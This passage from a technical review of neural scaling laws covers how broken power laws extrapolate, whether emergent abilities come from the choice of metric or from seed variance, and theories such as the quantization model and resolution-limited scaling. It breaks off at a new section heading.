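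The benchmark's extrapolations are not very demanding, because the test points lie at most a factor of two above the largest fitted point. Over that distance, an error of 0.1 in the exponent shifts the forecast by only 7%. The benchmark therefore mostly tests whether a formula gets the slope right at the upper end of the fitted data. BNSL has an advantage here because its last segment doesn't have to agree with the early points, whereas M1 has to average over all the points. It would have been useful to include M2 fitted only to the points above the last break, to show how much of the advantage comes from ignoring earlier points.

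Unless they say otherwise, Caballero and colleagues also show the region around or next to a single break, which they fitted to the smaller-scale points. These tests therefore usually check whether the formula can continue a curve after a bend has at least begun, not whether it can predict a bend before it starts.

Outside the benchmark, the paper has dozens of other extrapolations, from robotics to molecules, and some reach much further. One goes more than 100,000 times beyond the fitted compute, to GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's own code. But many rest on very few points. For several language tasks, Caballero and colleagues fitted seven sizes of GPT-3 and predicted the eighth, which was over ten times larger. A formula with one break has six constants, so fitting seven points barely tests it. They present these tasks as examples where seven points were enough, and say that many other tasks would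 need considerably more because results vary too much between seeds. A test of how accuracy changes with input length has only four points in total, and at least one is a test point, so the fit uses at most three.

Caballero and colleagues compared BNSL with M3 on two tasks using compute-optimal vision models, and the differences were within the error bars. On one task, the error was 0.0088 for BNSL and 0.0147 for M3, each uncertain by 0.005 or more. On the other, the errors were 0.0054 and 0.0057.

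### The authors' reply

Caballero and colleagues argue that flexibility alone would not produce accurate extrapolations, and that they often need only a few breaks. This is a fair reply to the charge that the formula merely traces the data, because a badly overfitted curve usually becomes inaccurate soon after the last fitted point, and most of theirs did not.

Critics in a forum discussion of the paper objected that the formula doesn't predict when the next break will come, and that it has many constants with no causal explanation. Caballero replied that the next break can be predicted from smaller scales only if its width, f, is large enough, and that even then the prediction requires a very large number of seeds.

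In the worked example, at x = 1,000, a tenth of the way to the break, the curve with the wide break is already 3.7% below the first segment, while the curve with the sharp break is lower by only a few parts in a trillion. Even at x = 5,000, the sharp break has lowered the curve by only 0.004%. If single training runs vary by 1%, it would take about 65,000 runs at that scale to reduce the noise in their average to the size of that drop. The objection is therefore mostly right. BNSL has parameters for the next break, but if that break is sharp, the data before it contain no usable information for setting them. Caballero and colleagues say much the same in the paper, and found it in their own experiment on adding four-digit numbers.

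Critics are also right that the formula doesn't explain the values of c_i and d_i. Constants fitted to one task therefore don't carry over to another.

### A re-test with Bayesian methods

In *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison. They mainly wanted to test their own method, which also estimates how uncertain each forecast is, but they fitted BNSL themselves as a baseline. The next table shows their averages for M4 and for their fit of BNSL. The middle column averages the errors that Caballero and colleagues published for the same tasks.

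| Dataset | M4 | BNSL, published in 2022 | BNSL, re-test of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.0158 | 0.0059 | 0.0121 |
| Birds 200 | 0.0302 | 0.0158 | 0.0242 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0315 | 0.0278 | 0.0351 |
| Caltech101 | 0.0886 | 0.0769 | 0.0911 |
| Machine translation | 0.0208 | 0.0099 | 0.0184 |
| BIG-Bench | 0.0123 | 0.0068 | 0.0164 |
| Next-token prediction | 0.0009 | 0.0007 | 0.0016 |

BNSL has a lower average error than M4 on all seven datasets in the 2022 figures, but on only three in the re-test. Over all 72 vision tasks, the two were practically tied in the re-test, with average errors of 0.0406 for BNSL and 0.0415 for M4.

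The M4 averages agree almost exactly with those from the 2022 paper, so both teams ran the same test, and the difference must lie in how they fitted BNSL. Lee and colleagues obtained the code from its authors, but it did not cover how to choose the number of breaks or which points to discard. They report that they asked for clarification and received no answer. They then tried four procedures based on the paper's description. They chose the number of breaks by testing on either the last 10% of the fitted points or the final point alone, each with and without discarding early points.

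Depending on these choices, the average vision error ranged from 0.0406 to 0.0576, and the two procedures that discarded early points did worst. The table uses the procedure that did best on vision, and the other three all did worse than M4. Caballero and colleagues may have fit their own formula more skilfully. But a forecaster who has only the published description should expect results closer to those of the re-test, so the 69.44% probably overstates how well BNSL performs in ordinary use.

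Lee and colleagues also added data from outside the original benchmark. These included 192 curves of loss against tokens seen, taken from ColPret, a collection of training records from many language models. BNSL did worst of the five formulas on the ColPret curves, with an average error of 0.100, against 0.041 for M4 and 0.055 for M2. On 16 double-descent curves it did best, with 0.047 against 0.091 for M4. BNSL's extra constants help when a curve has a bend that simpler formulas can't follow, but they probably do harm when the curve is simple and noise gets fitted as a break. Caballero has also claimed that sigmoids (S-shaped curves) do not extrapolate neural network performance accurately. M4 was meant to be sigmoid-like, and its results don't support so general a claim.

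### Formulas with fewer freedoms

Lee and colleagues kept the idea of breaks but replaced the formula with a transformer. They generated 1.6 million artificial scaling curves, including some that fall smoothly, some with one to three breaks, and some that fall, rise and fall again. They then trained the transformer to predict the rest of each curve from its first part. Given the beginning of a real curve, it produces a probability distribution for the points that follow. Because it has learned which shapes are common, it can treat a small wiggle as noise unless there is good evidence for a break.

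Its average error was 0.028 on the vision tasks, 0.019 on the language tasks, 0.027 on ColPret and 0.034 on double descent. BNSL and M4 had higher errors on all four. Part of this success may come from tuning, since the researchers adjusted the artificial curves by hand until they looked like real ones from various fields.

They also trained versions of the transformer on more limited sets of artificial curves. Adding breaks to curves that only fall reduced the error from 0.038 to 0.032 on vision and from 0.032 to 0.027 on ColPret, but made no difference on language. This is decent evidence, independent of the BNSL formula and how it is fitted, that breaks are a real feature of scaling data.

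Like the formula, though, the transformer can't anticipate a new break in a falling curve. When Lee and colleagues made training examples from falling curves with breaks, they hid only points beyond the last break, so the transformer never learned to expect another. They reasoned that almost anything could happen at an unseen break, and that preparing for one would make the forecasts too vague. The transformer's uncertainty ranges therefore cover noise and doubt about the current trend, but not the chance that the trend will change.

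In 2022, Caballero and colleagues thought it fairly likely that some variant of the smoothly broken power law is the true form of many scaling curves. The 2026 paper keeps that family but uses fewer free constants. It reports that reversals always seem to follow a sum of two power laws, y = b·x^(−c) + g·x^h, where one term falls and the other rises. This is a BNSL with one break and f1 = 1/(c + h), so the size of the break determines its width. Bends into and out of flat regions appear to obey a similar rule, which leaves only the remaining breaks needing a free constant for width.

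The new formula, UNSL, builds in these rules and lets several quantities vary at once, such as model size and training time. Caballero and colleagues compared it with a plain extension of BNSL to several inputs. Given enough breaks, each formula can approximate any curve the other can, so any difference in their results is not due to one being more flexible. UNSL extrapolated best on 14 of 23 vision tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks, while the plain extension did best on two vision tasks and no language tasks. UNSL's developers ran this comparison themselves, as BNSL's developers did in 2022.

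## Breaks that come from the way performance is measured

The BNSL formula describes a bend but does not explain it. The model may be improving steadily, with the bend coming from the rule that turns its answers into a score. Such a bend can disappear when researchers score the same answers differently, so forecasters should not mistake it for a sudden change in the model.

### Marking a whole answer right or wrong

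Suppose a task has a ten-token answer that counts as right only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10. In the table, the loss per token is −ln p. The last column assumes that this loss falls as a power law in model size with an exponent of 0.5 and no floor.

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token (nats) | Wrong tokens per answer | Whole answer right | Relative model size |
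|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 5 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.223 | 2 | 11% | 10 |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.5 | 60% | 180 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.1 | 90% | 4,800 |

A tenfold increase in model size adds 11 percentage points to the score, and a further increase of about nineteenfold adds another 49. The model's loss per token follows a single power law throughout, but someone who saw only the scores would suspect that the model had suddenly learned the task.

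Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, put this in general form. If the loss per token is (N/k)^(−c) for a model with N parameters, where k and c are constants, then for an answer of L tokens

accuracy ≈ exp(−L·(N/k)^(−c))

The error rate is 1 minus this. For small models, the exponential is close to zero and the error rate stays near 1. For large models, the error rate is approximately L·(N/k)^(−c), a power law with exponent c. The exponent therefore changes from 0 to c, which is a break by the usual definition, even though the loss per token has no break.

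The position of this break depends on the length of the answer, L. The change in slope is half complete when accuracy reaches about 28%, whatever L is. If the answer is ten times longer, reaching that accuracy requires a tenth of the loss per token, which takes a model 100 times larger when c = 0.5.

Short tests make the plateau look flatter than it is. A model with a true accuracy of 0.1% will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten, so it appears unable to do the task.

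### Emergent abilities as reported in 2022

The debate about metrics began with the emergent abilities that Wei and colleagues described. Their main evidence was eight tasks given to five families of language models with few-shot prompts, which contain a few solved examples. One task was to add and subtract three-digit numbers and multiply two-digit ones. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on it until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did until they reached 68 billion.

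Another task, Word in Context, tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla scored no better than guessing even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. PaLM later beat guessing without the major changes they had suggested, with roughly five times the training compute of the largest of those earlier models. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

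They also measured cross-entropy loss on the correct answers for six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, and found that it was already improving among small models whose scores were still near chance. They accepted that all-or-nothing marking could make gradual progress look like emergence, but did not think this fully explained the jumps. Jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where the model does not have to get a long answer entirely right, and the loss did not indicate the scale at which the score would rise.

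### The mirage argument

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the metric could explain much more than Wei and colleagues had allowed. They tested this in three ways.

The researchers first tested four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When they required an exact match, scores on answers of four or five digits jumped as the models got larger. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, and found that performance improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers became longer, consistent with the formula p^L for an answer of L tokens, each correct with probability p.

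Next, they examined published BIG-Bench results. At most 5 of its 39 metrics showed signs of emergence. Two of them, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, accounted for more than 92% of the emergent cases that Wei had marked by hand. They then rescored multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA's performance had jumped, using the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, so a lower score is better.

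Finally, they deliberately created jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of emergence. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct pictures, and the average error fell steadily as the networks grew. But when they counted only pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. They got a similar result with a transformer that classified sequences of handwritten characters, when they counted a sequence as correct only if every character was right.

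The arithmetic results are the best evidence here because the outputs stayed the same and the effect of answer length matched a prediction. But there were only four models, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next, so a curve that looks smooth through these points could still bend sharply between them. The 92% figure is weaker evidence because it does not show how often non-emergent BIG-Bench results use the same two metrics. If most tasks use these metrics, most emergent cases will use them too.

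Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo also warn that some apparent jumps may be due to chance, since BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families. They put the number of combinations at around a million. Multiplying these figures gives about 90,000, which is still enough that some jumps could appear by chance.

In an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Schaeffer said, "The mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric." The paper makes the narrower claim that some previously reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and it doesn't rule out emergent abilities in language models. It also leaves open that real breaks of the kind Caballero and colleagues describe could exist alongside those created by a metric.

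### How wrong answers spoil a multiple-choice trend

Answer length cannot explain irregular curves on multiple-choice tests, where the model only has to rank a few options. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues looked for another cause in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024; presented at ICML 2025). They tested five families of open models, with up to 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks.

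They broke the calculation of accuracy into steps:

1. Take the log-probability that the model gives the right answer, out of everything it could write next.
2. Convert the log-probability into a probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of all the listed options. The result is the right answer's share.
4. Mark the question right if the right answer has the largest share.

For each question, Schaeffer and colleagues measured how well the result of each step correlated with training compute across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, the log-probability correlated above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. The second step leaves the order of the models unchanged, so it doesn't affect rank correlations. After the third step, only about 40% of questions still had a correlation above 0.75. Converting shares into accuracy weakened the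 correlations further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

The trend deteriorates at the third step because that step brings the wrong options into the calculation. The next table gives invented numbers for three models answering the same question, which has four options.

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the right answer | −3.9 | −3.2 | −2.5 |
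| Probability of the right answer | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Probability of the strongest wrong answer | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Probability of the other two wrong answers together | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Share of the right answer | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| Brier score | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Marked | Right | Wrong | Right |

The log-probability of the right answer rises by the same amount with each increase in model size. The medium model still gets the question wrong because the probability of one wrong answer has risen even faster. Forecasting whether a model will answer correctly therefore also requires forecasting the probability of that wrong answer.

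The effects of changes in the probability of wrong answers may not cancel out when scores are averaged over many questions. If a wrong answer gains probability and overtakes the right one, the model loses a mark. If a wrong answer to another question loses the same amount of probability, the model gains a mark only if that answer had been ahead of the right one. For the same reason, the average probability of wrong answers across a benchmark is a poor guide to any one question.

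The Brier score does not solve the problem either. In the invented example, it gets worse and then better, just as the mark does. Schaeffer and colleagues found that it correlated with compute about as well as the right answer's share of the probability did, and far less well than the log-probability. The remedy proposed in 2023 is therefore limited, because the Brier score can turn a jump into a gradual change but can't recover the information lost when the wrong options entered the calculation.

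Some of the drop at the fourth step is purely mathematical. If only the largest tenth of models get a question right, the rank correlation between all the models' marks and compute cannot exceed about 0.52, even if the trend has no exceptions. This limit doesn't explain the larger drop, from 90% to 40%, which happens before anyone marks answers right or wrong.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute increases. A model may first learn what kind of answer fits the question and only later which answer is correct. Accuracy would then stay near chance while the log-probability of the right answer improved. The researchers suggest fitting a separate trend to each wrong option on each question. But for a given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude,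 so it is unclear whether such trends would extrapolate.

### Thresholds that persist under finer metrics

Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists did not think the mirage paper had fully dispelled the idea of emergence. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave the most direct experimental reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 datasets. When they plotted scores against training loss instead of size or compute, models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters fell on the same curve for each dataset.

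On eight of the datasets, scores improved from the start. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose. These four were MMLU, C-Eval (Chinese exam questions), GSM8K (math word problems), and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability of the correct option showed the same threshold. The Brier score started improving earlier, but they argue that this doesn't show knowledge of the subject. On four-option questions, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, and one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Neither uses the question, so only scores below 0.75 are better than guessing. The models they tested did not get below 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold.

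Du and colleagues make the same objection to the LaMDA results in the mirage paper by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo. They inferred from the low Brier scores that Schaeffer and colleagues had divided them by the number of options, but did not confirm it. If they did, only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing on the four tasks shown, so the emergence is still there.

The MMLU threshold is good evidence that a continuous metric does not always remove a break. The test has 14,042 questions and a standard error at chance of only about 0.4 percentage points, so a shortage of questions can't explain the plateau. The evidence for mathematics is weaker because Du and colleagues did not apply a continuous metric to the two GSM8K sets. Those sets require the final answer to match exactly, so all-or-nothing marking could still account for some of the effect. The value of 2.2 applies only to the training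 text and tokeniser that Du and colleagues used.

### When pass or fail is the right measure

Even when a metric creates a break, the break can matter in practice. If a model copies nine of an account number's ten digits correctly, the payment still goes to the wrong account. A user who needs the whole number right experiences the jump from 11% to 60% and doesn't benefit from the steady improvement per digit. But a few wrong words in a draft translation may be easy to correct, so a measure that gives partial credit better reflects the draft's value to the user.

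Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo concede that the best metric depends on what people want, and that they know of no research on whether human judgement itself has thresholds. Their argument is therefore more useful for forecasting than for deciding whether an ability matters. If a finer metric follows a steady trend, forecasters may be able to use it to predict when the pass rate will rise.

### One training run at each scale

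A misleading jump can also come from training only one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used hundreds of seeds to train small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results fell into two groups, with some runs generalising well to the longer numbers and others doing poorly.

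As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy rose gradually, as did the average accuracy of those runs. The main exception was among the smallest models, where successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers. Zhao and colleagues interpret three layers as the minimum capacity for the task. A researcher with one run per size would probably have placed the threshold at a larger size, where most runs succeed.

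Suppose, for example, that a training run scores either 5% or 95%, and that the chance of scoring 95% is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four increasing model sizes. The average score rises evenly, from 23% to 41%, 59% and 77%. But a researcher who trains one model at each size won't see this steady rise. They have a 54% chance of seeing a single jump from 5% to 95%, a 39% chance of seeing at least one drop from 95% to 5%, and an 8% chance of seeing the same score at all four sizes (the figures are rounded).

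The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any single token of the answer.

They found a similar split in language models. They took Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained models, replaced the final attention layer and the output layer with random values, and continued training on news text mixed with MMLU questions, using 80 different seeds. When 10% of the data came from MMLU, some of the 500-million-parameter models scored near 0% because they failed to answer in the required format. The rest scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The split was also statistically significant in the loss on MMLU answers (p < 0.001). All of the 1.5-billion-parameter models scored around 25% or higher. General training loss formed a single cluster, so the split was not just ordinary variation between runs.

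Variation between random seeds can also make average performance fall as models grow. On a counting task, average accuracy fell over some ranges of model size because runs were less likely to succeed, although the average among successful runs did not fall.

These experiments are convincing for small models, but it is unclear how often the same thing happens in full-scale training. Randomising the last layers of a finished model is also a much smaller change than training a new model from scratch. Averaging over seeds doesn't flatten every bend, since the four-digit addition curve of Caballero and colleagues stayed steep. When results split into successes and failures, a forecaster needs to estimate both the chance that a run succeeds and how well a successful run performs, because a developer who trains one very large model gets only one result.

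### Testing whether a break is in the model

The following checks help separate a break in the model from one caused by the marking rule or by a lack of data.

| Check | Result if the break is an artefact | Result if the break is in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Score the same outputs token by token | The finer score follows one trend | The finer score bends at the same scale |
| Use shorter and longer answers | The break moves as p^L predicts | The break stays near the same scale |
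| Add test questions | The plateau turns out to be low but rising scores | The plateau stays at chance |
| On multiple-choice tests, record the probability of every option | The right option gains steadily on the wrong ones | The right option starts to gain only at the break |
| Train several seeds at each size | The share of successful runs changes gradually | Most runs improve at about the same scale |

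A finer score that improves smoothly can still hide an abrupt change in a few tokens or questions if it averages over many. Zhao and colleagues found some clusters in the loss that did not show up in accuracy. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends looking at subsets of the questions as well, because mixing easy and hard ones can create an apparent threshold. It also recommends comparing prompts with and without solved examples, since a jump may reflect the ability to use the examples rather than the skill being tested.

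If the break remains after these checks, the next step is to look inside the network. For instance, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) looks for several continuous measures that jump at the same time.

By these checks, the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic is mostly an artefact of the scoring. It disappears under a finer score, and accuracy falls with answer length as expected. The MMLU threshold that Du and colleagues found probably reflects a real change in the models, because it persists under a continuous metric and appears at the same loss in models of different sizes. That change may be in how models handle the multiple-choice format rather than in what they know, since Zhao and colleagues attribute jumps on MMLU to models learning the format. Asking the same questions without listed options would help show whether knowledge also changes abruptly.

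## Breaks that come from what a network learns

A threshold like the one on MMLU could reflect a real change in the models even though their loss falls smoothly. This is possible if a network learns a very large number of separate skills, each abruptly, because the loss averages over all of them.

### A smooth curve made of small steps

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this idea into a formula. They assume that predicting text takes a long list of separate facts and skills, which they call quanta. At any moment a network either has a given skill or lacks it. Networks learn the most frequently used skills first, and the frequency of use falls as a power law down the list. Skill number k helps with a fraction

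p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / Z

of all predictions. The constant α sets how quickly skills become rare, and Z makes the fractions add up to 1.

Suppose that each prediction depends on a single skill, and that it costs a loss of b before the network has that skill and a afterwards. A network with the first n skills then has a loss of a on every prediction, plus an extra b − a on those that need a later skill:

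L(n) = a + (b − a)·(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

For large n, the sum is close to the integral of k^(−(α+1))/Z from n to infinity, which is n^(−α)/(α·Z). Therefore

L(n) ≈ a + (b − a)/(α·Z) · n^(−α)

This is a power law with floor a and exponent α. The exponent is one less than that of the frequencies because the remaining loss is a sum over the whole tail of unlearned skills.

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the loss falls with exponent α in model size. For data, Michaud and colleagues assume that a network needs at least τ examples to learn a skill. A training set of D examples contains about D·p_k that use skill k, so the last skill learned, n, satisfies D·p_n = τ. This means n grows as D^(1/(α+1)), and the exponent for data is α/(α+1). With α = 0.5, the exponents are 0.5 for parameters and 0.33 for data.

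The formula also implies that learning skill n removes about α/n of the reducible loss. With α = 0.5, the tenth skill removes about 5% and the thousandth about 0.05%, so the steps shrink and the curve gets smoother as models grow.

### When one skill leaves a step

In this model, a skill that accounts for much of the loss is among the most used, so the network learns it early. A large step can come late only if one of the assumptions fails. For example, the skill might take far more parameters than the others, or build on many skills that the network has to learn first. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real skills may depend on one another.

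The table shows such a case, with α = 0.5, a = 0 and b = 1. An extra skill adds 0.05 to the loss until the network has learned 1,000 ordinary skills.

| Ordinary skills learned | Loss without the extra skill | Loss with it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.236 | 0.286 |
| 100 | 0.076 | 0.126 |
| 1,000, just before the extra skill | 0.024 | 0.074 |
| 1,000, just after it | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| 10,000 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

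Until the network learns the extra skill, the loss from lacking it looks exactly like a floor of 0.05. A forecaster with data up to that point would conclude that more scale could remove at most another 0.024 of loss. Instead, the loss drops by two-thirds at once and then keeps falling with an exponent of 0.5, as it would have if there had been no extra skill to learn. Strictly, this is a jump in level, not a break. If the network learned the extra skill gradually, a BNSL fit would need three breaks: where the curve flattens, where it steepens, and where it returns to its old slope.

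The model produces a true break if the frequencies follow two power laws. If they fall as k^(−1.5) for common skills and as k^(−2) for rare ones, the loss exponent rises from 0.5 to 1. The list of skills may also be finite. Zhao and Ren show that with finitely many features to learn, the error eventually falls exponentially with more data, which is faster than any power law.

### Tests of the quantization model

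Michaud and colleagues first tested the model on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether the number of 1s among three particular bits was odd or even. The researchers made some subtasks more common than others, following a power law with α = 0.4, and trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. Each subtask had a rough scale below which networks failed and above which they succeeded. The average loss over all subtasks followed a power law.

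The exponents did not match the formula well. For training time, the predicted exponent was 0.29 and the measured one was 0.45, partly because networks learned the rare subtasks faster than the theory assumes. For parameters, the exponent was too low when α was small and too high when α was large. The experiment shows that many abrupt gains can add up to a power law, but the formula for the exponent is only approximate, even on data designed to fit it.

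The evidence from language is weaker. In the Pythia models, loss fell with an exponent of 0.083 over the first six sizes, but the seventh did not fit the trend. Predictions of most tokens improved at several sizes, while some improved suddenly at one. Michaud and colleagues interpret gradual improvement as a sign that a token draws on several skills. They concede that smooth learning might be a simpler assumption, and that some sudden drops could be noise because they had only one training run per size.

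They also tried to measure the frequencies of skills directly. If α is 0.083, frequencies should fall with a slope of −1.08. The researchers sorted 10,000 tokens into groups by how each would change the network's parameters in training, assuming that tokens in the same group use the same skill. The group sizes fell with a slope of −1.24. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, over twice the α they were trying to confirm. On the artificial task, where the true slope was −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1. The result is compatible with the model and with many others.

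*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the power law of skill frequencies that Michaud and colleagues had to assume. It also suggests that networks learn skills gradually and in parallel rather than one after another. That would make the steps less abrupt and give forecasters more warning.

Zhao and Ren separate how often a feature occurs from how much it matters. If the frequency of feature r falls as r^(−u) and its contribution to the error falls as r^(−v), the scaling exponent for data is (v − 1)/u. Setting both u and v to α + 1 gives the α/(α + 1) of the quantization model. With u = 1.5, raising v from 1.5 to 2 doubles the exponent from 0.33 to 0.67, so a change in how much rare features matter could cause a break even if feature frequencies followed a single power law. The derivation assumes that a network learns a feature the first time it sees it. They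 illustrated the result with calculated curves but did not test it on trained networks.

### Abrupt learning during training

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known example of a language model learning something abruptly, the formation of induction heads. An attention head is a component of a transformer that draws information from earlier tokens. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. If "Marie Curie" has appeared once in a text, the head makes the model more likely to predict "Curie" after the next "Marie".

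These heads form within a short window of training, during which the loss curve has a visible bump. One-layer models do not have the bump. Olsson and colleagues point out that the loss is an average over many thousands of tokens, so learning a skill such as arithmetic would change it too little to see. Repeated phrases are common in most kinds of text, which probably explains why the effect of this skill is visible.

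*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reproduces the change in a small transformer trained to label an item using labelled examples in the prompt. The network first learned to choose at random between the two labels in the prompt and ignore the other three. Then its loss suddenly fell almost to zero and its accuracy rose to 99.99%, just as induction heads formed in the second layer. Removing the direct contribution of the first layer's heads reduced accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, which is good evidence that the induction heads were responsible for the high accuracy.

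Grokking is a different kind of abrupt change, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues found it in networks trained on small datasets generated by an algorithm. The networks' accuracy on new examples rose from chance to perfect, sometimes well after they had overfitted the training set, and networks with smaller datasets needed more training. Nanda and colleagues (2023), who studied the inner workings of grokking, conjectured that abrupt changes may be ubiquitous. Michaud and colleagues say this conjecture strongly influenced their model.

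Later work suggests that grokking depends heavily on the training setup. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, trace it to the size of the network's weights. Training loss can be low at any sufficiently large weight size, but test loss is low only in a middle range. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its training data long before its weights shrink into that range. Liu and colleagues used this explanation to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to remove it from the algorithmic tasks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking even in linear regression, and could induce it by adding irrelevant inputs. Because researchers can add or remove the delay, it is poor evidence that a network must learn a skill abruptly. Grokking may also matter less for large language models, which see much of their training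 text only a few times and so have less opportunity to overfit it.

Induction heads and grokking both appear in a single network during training, whereas a scaling curve for model size compares different networks after training. Changes during training can still produce a jump in that curve. If a small, a medium and a large model acquire a skill after 150,000, 80,000 and 40,000 training steps, and every run stops at 100,000, the scores will jump between the small and the medium model. The position of this jump depends on when training stopped, because another 50,000 steps would give the small model the skill as well. More training does not help, however, if a model lacks the capacity for the skill. Researchers can tell these cases apart by training the smaller model for longer.

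### When a different resource sets the limit

A curve can also change slope because a different resource starts to limit accuracy, even if the network learns no new skill. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) works out the exponents for two kinds of limit.

In the resolution-limited regime, the model is large enough and the data are scarce. Real inputs such as photographs vary in d ways, far fewer than their number of pixels. The network fills in the gaps between its training examples, so its error depends on how far a new input is from the nearest example. Halving that distance takes 2^d times as many examples, so the distance shrinks as D^(−1/d), where D is the number of examples. If the network approximates the target by many flat pieces, the loss usually falls at least as fast as the fourth power of the distance, which gives an exponent of about 4/d, or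 0.2 when d = 20. The same argument holds for parameters when data are plentiful.

In the variance-limited regime, the model has a small, fixed size and the data are plentiful. As the dataset size D grows, the loss approaches the lowest value a model of this size can reach. The remaining gap comes from random differences between training sets and shrinks as 1/D, so the exponent is 1 whatever the data look like. If the dataset is small and fixed and the network becomes wider, the corresponding gap shrinks as 1/width.

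If a developer keeps the model size fixed and adds data, the exponent therefore starts near 4/d and later becomes 1. This crossover is a break by the usual definition. The M3 formula from the extrapolation contest, y = b·(1/x + g)^c, has this shape. With b = 1, c = 0.2 and g = 0.000001, the loss levels off at 0.063. The slope of the part above 0.063 is about −0.25 between x = 100 and x = 1,000, but −0.99 between 10 million and 100 million. The steeper slope makes little difference because the loss is already within 15% of its limit at the crossover, x = 1,000,000, so the whole loss would look like a plateau.

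*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) argues against describing these as separate regimes. In the linear models it analyses, one resource is always the bottleneck and has an exponent that depends on the data, while the others have an exponent of 1. A crossover happens when the bottleneck changes, so a developer who increases model size and data together may never encounter one.

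Bahri and colleagues tested the exponent of 4/d on networks that learned to imitate another network, because this let them choose d. The measured exponents were close to the prediction. The relationship was less clear on standard image datasets. Sorting CIFAR-100 images into broader classes did not change the exponent, but adding noise to the images in a similar dataset changed it a lot. Both results fit the idea that the exponent depends on the inputs and not on the labels. The exponent of 1 held across several network designs and datasets, but these experiments used either models of about 1,000 parameters or datasets of about 100 examples.

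*Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) applies the theory to models of molecules. It reports exponents of about 1 for model size and 0.54 for data, and concludes that data are the main bottleneck and that d is at least 7.4. This does not test the theory, because the paper calculates d from the data exponent, which d is supposed to explain. For deep networks, Bahri and colleagues derive an exponent of 1 for width, and the number of parameters grows roughly as the square of the width, so the exponent for parameters should be 0.5. An exponent of 1 for parameters applies to linear models, which the chemistry paper assumes its networks resemble.

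It is also unclear which theory of the exponent is right. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) identifies at least three distinct explanations of resolution-limited scaling, and *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) says it is unclear how such theories apply to large language models. This matters for forecasting because theories that all predict a straight line can imply different causes for a bend in it.

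### Tasks on which larger models do worse

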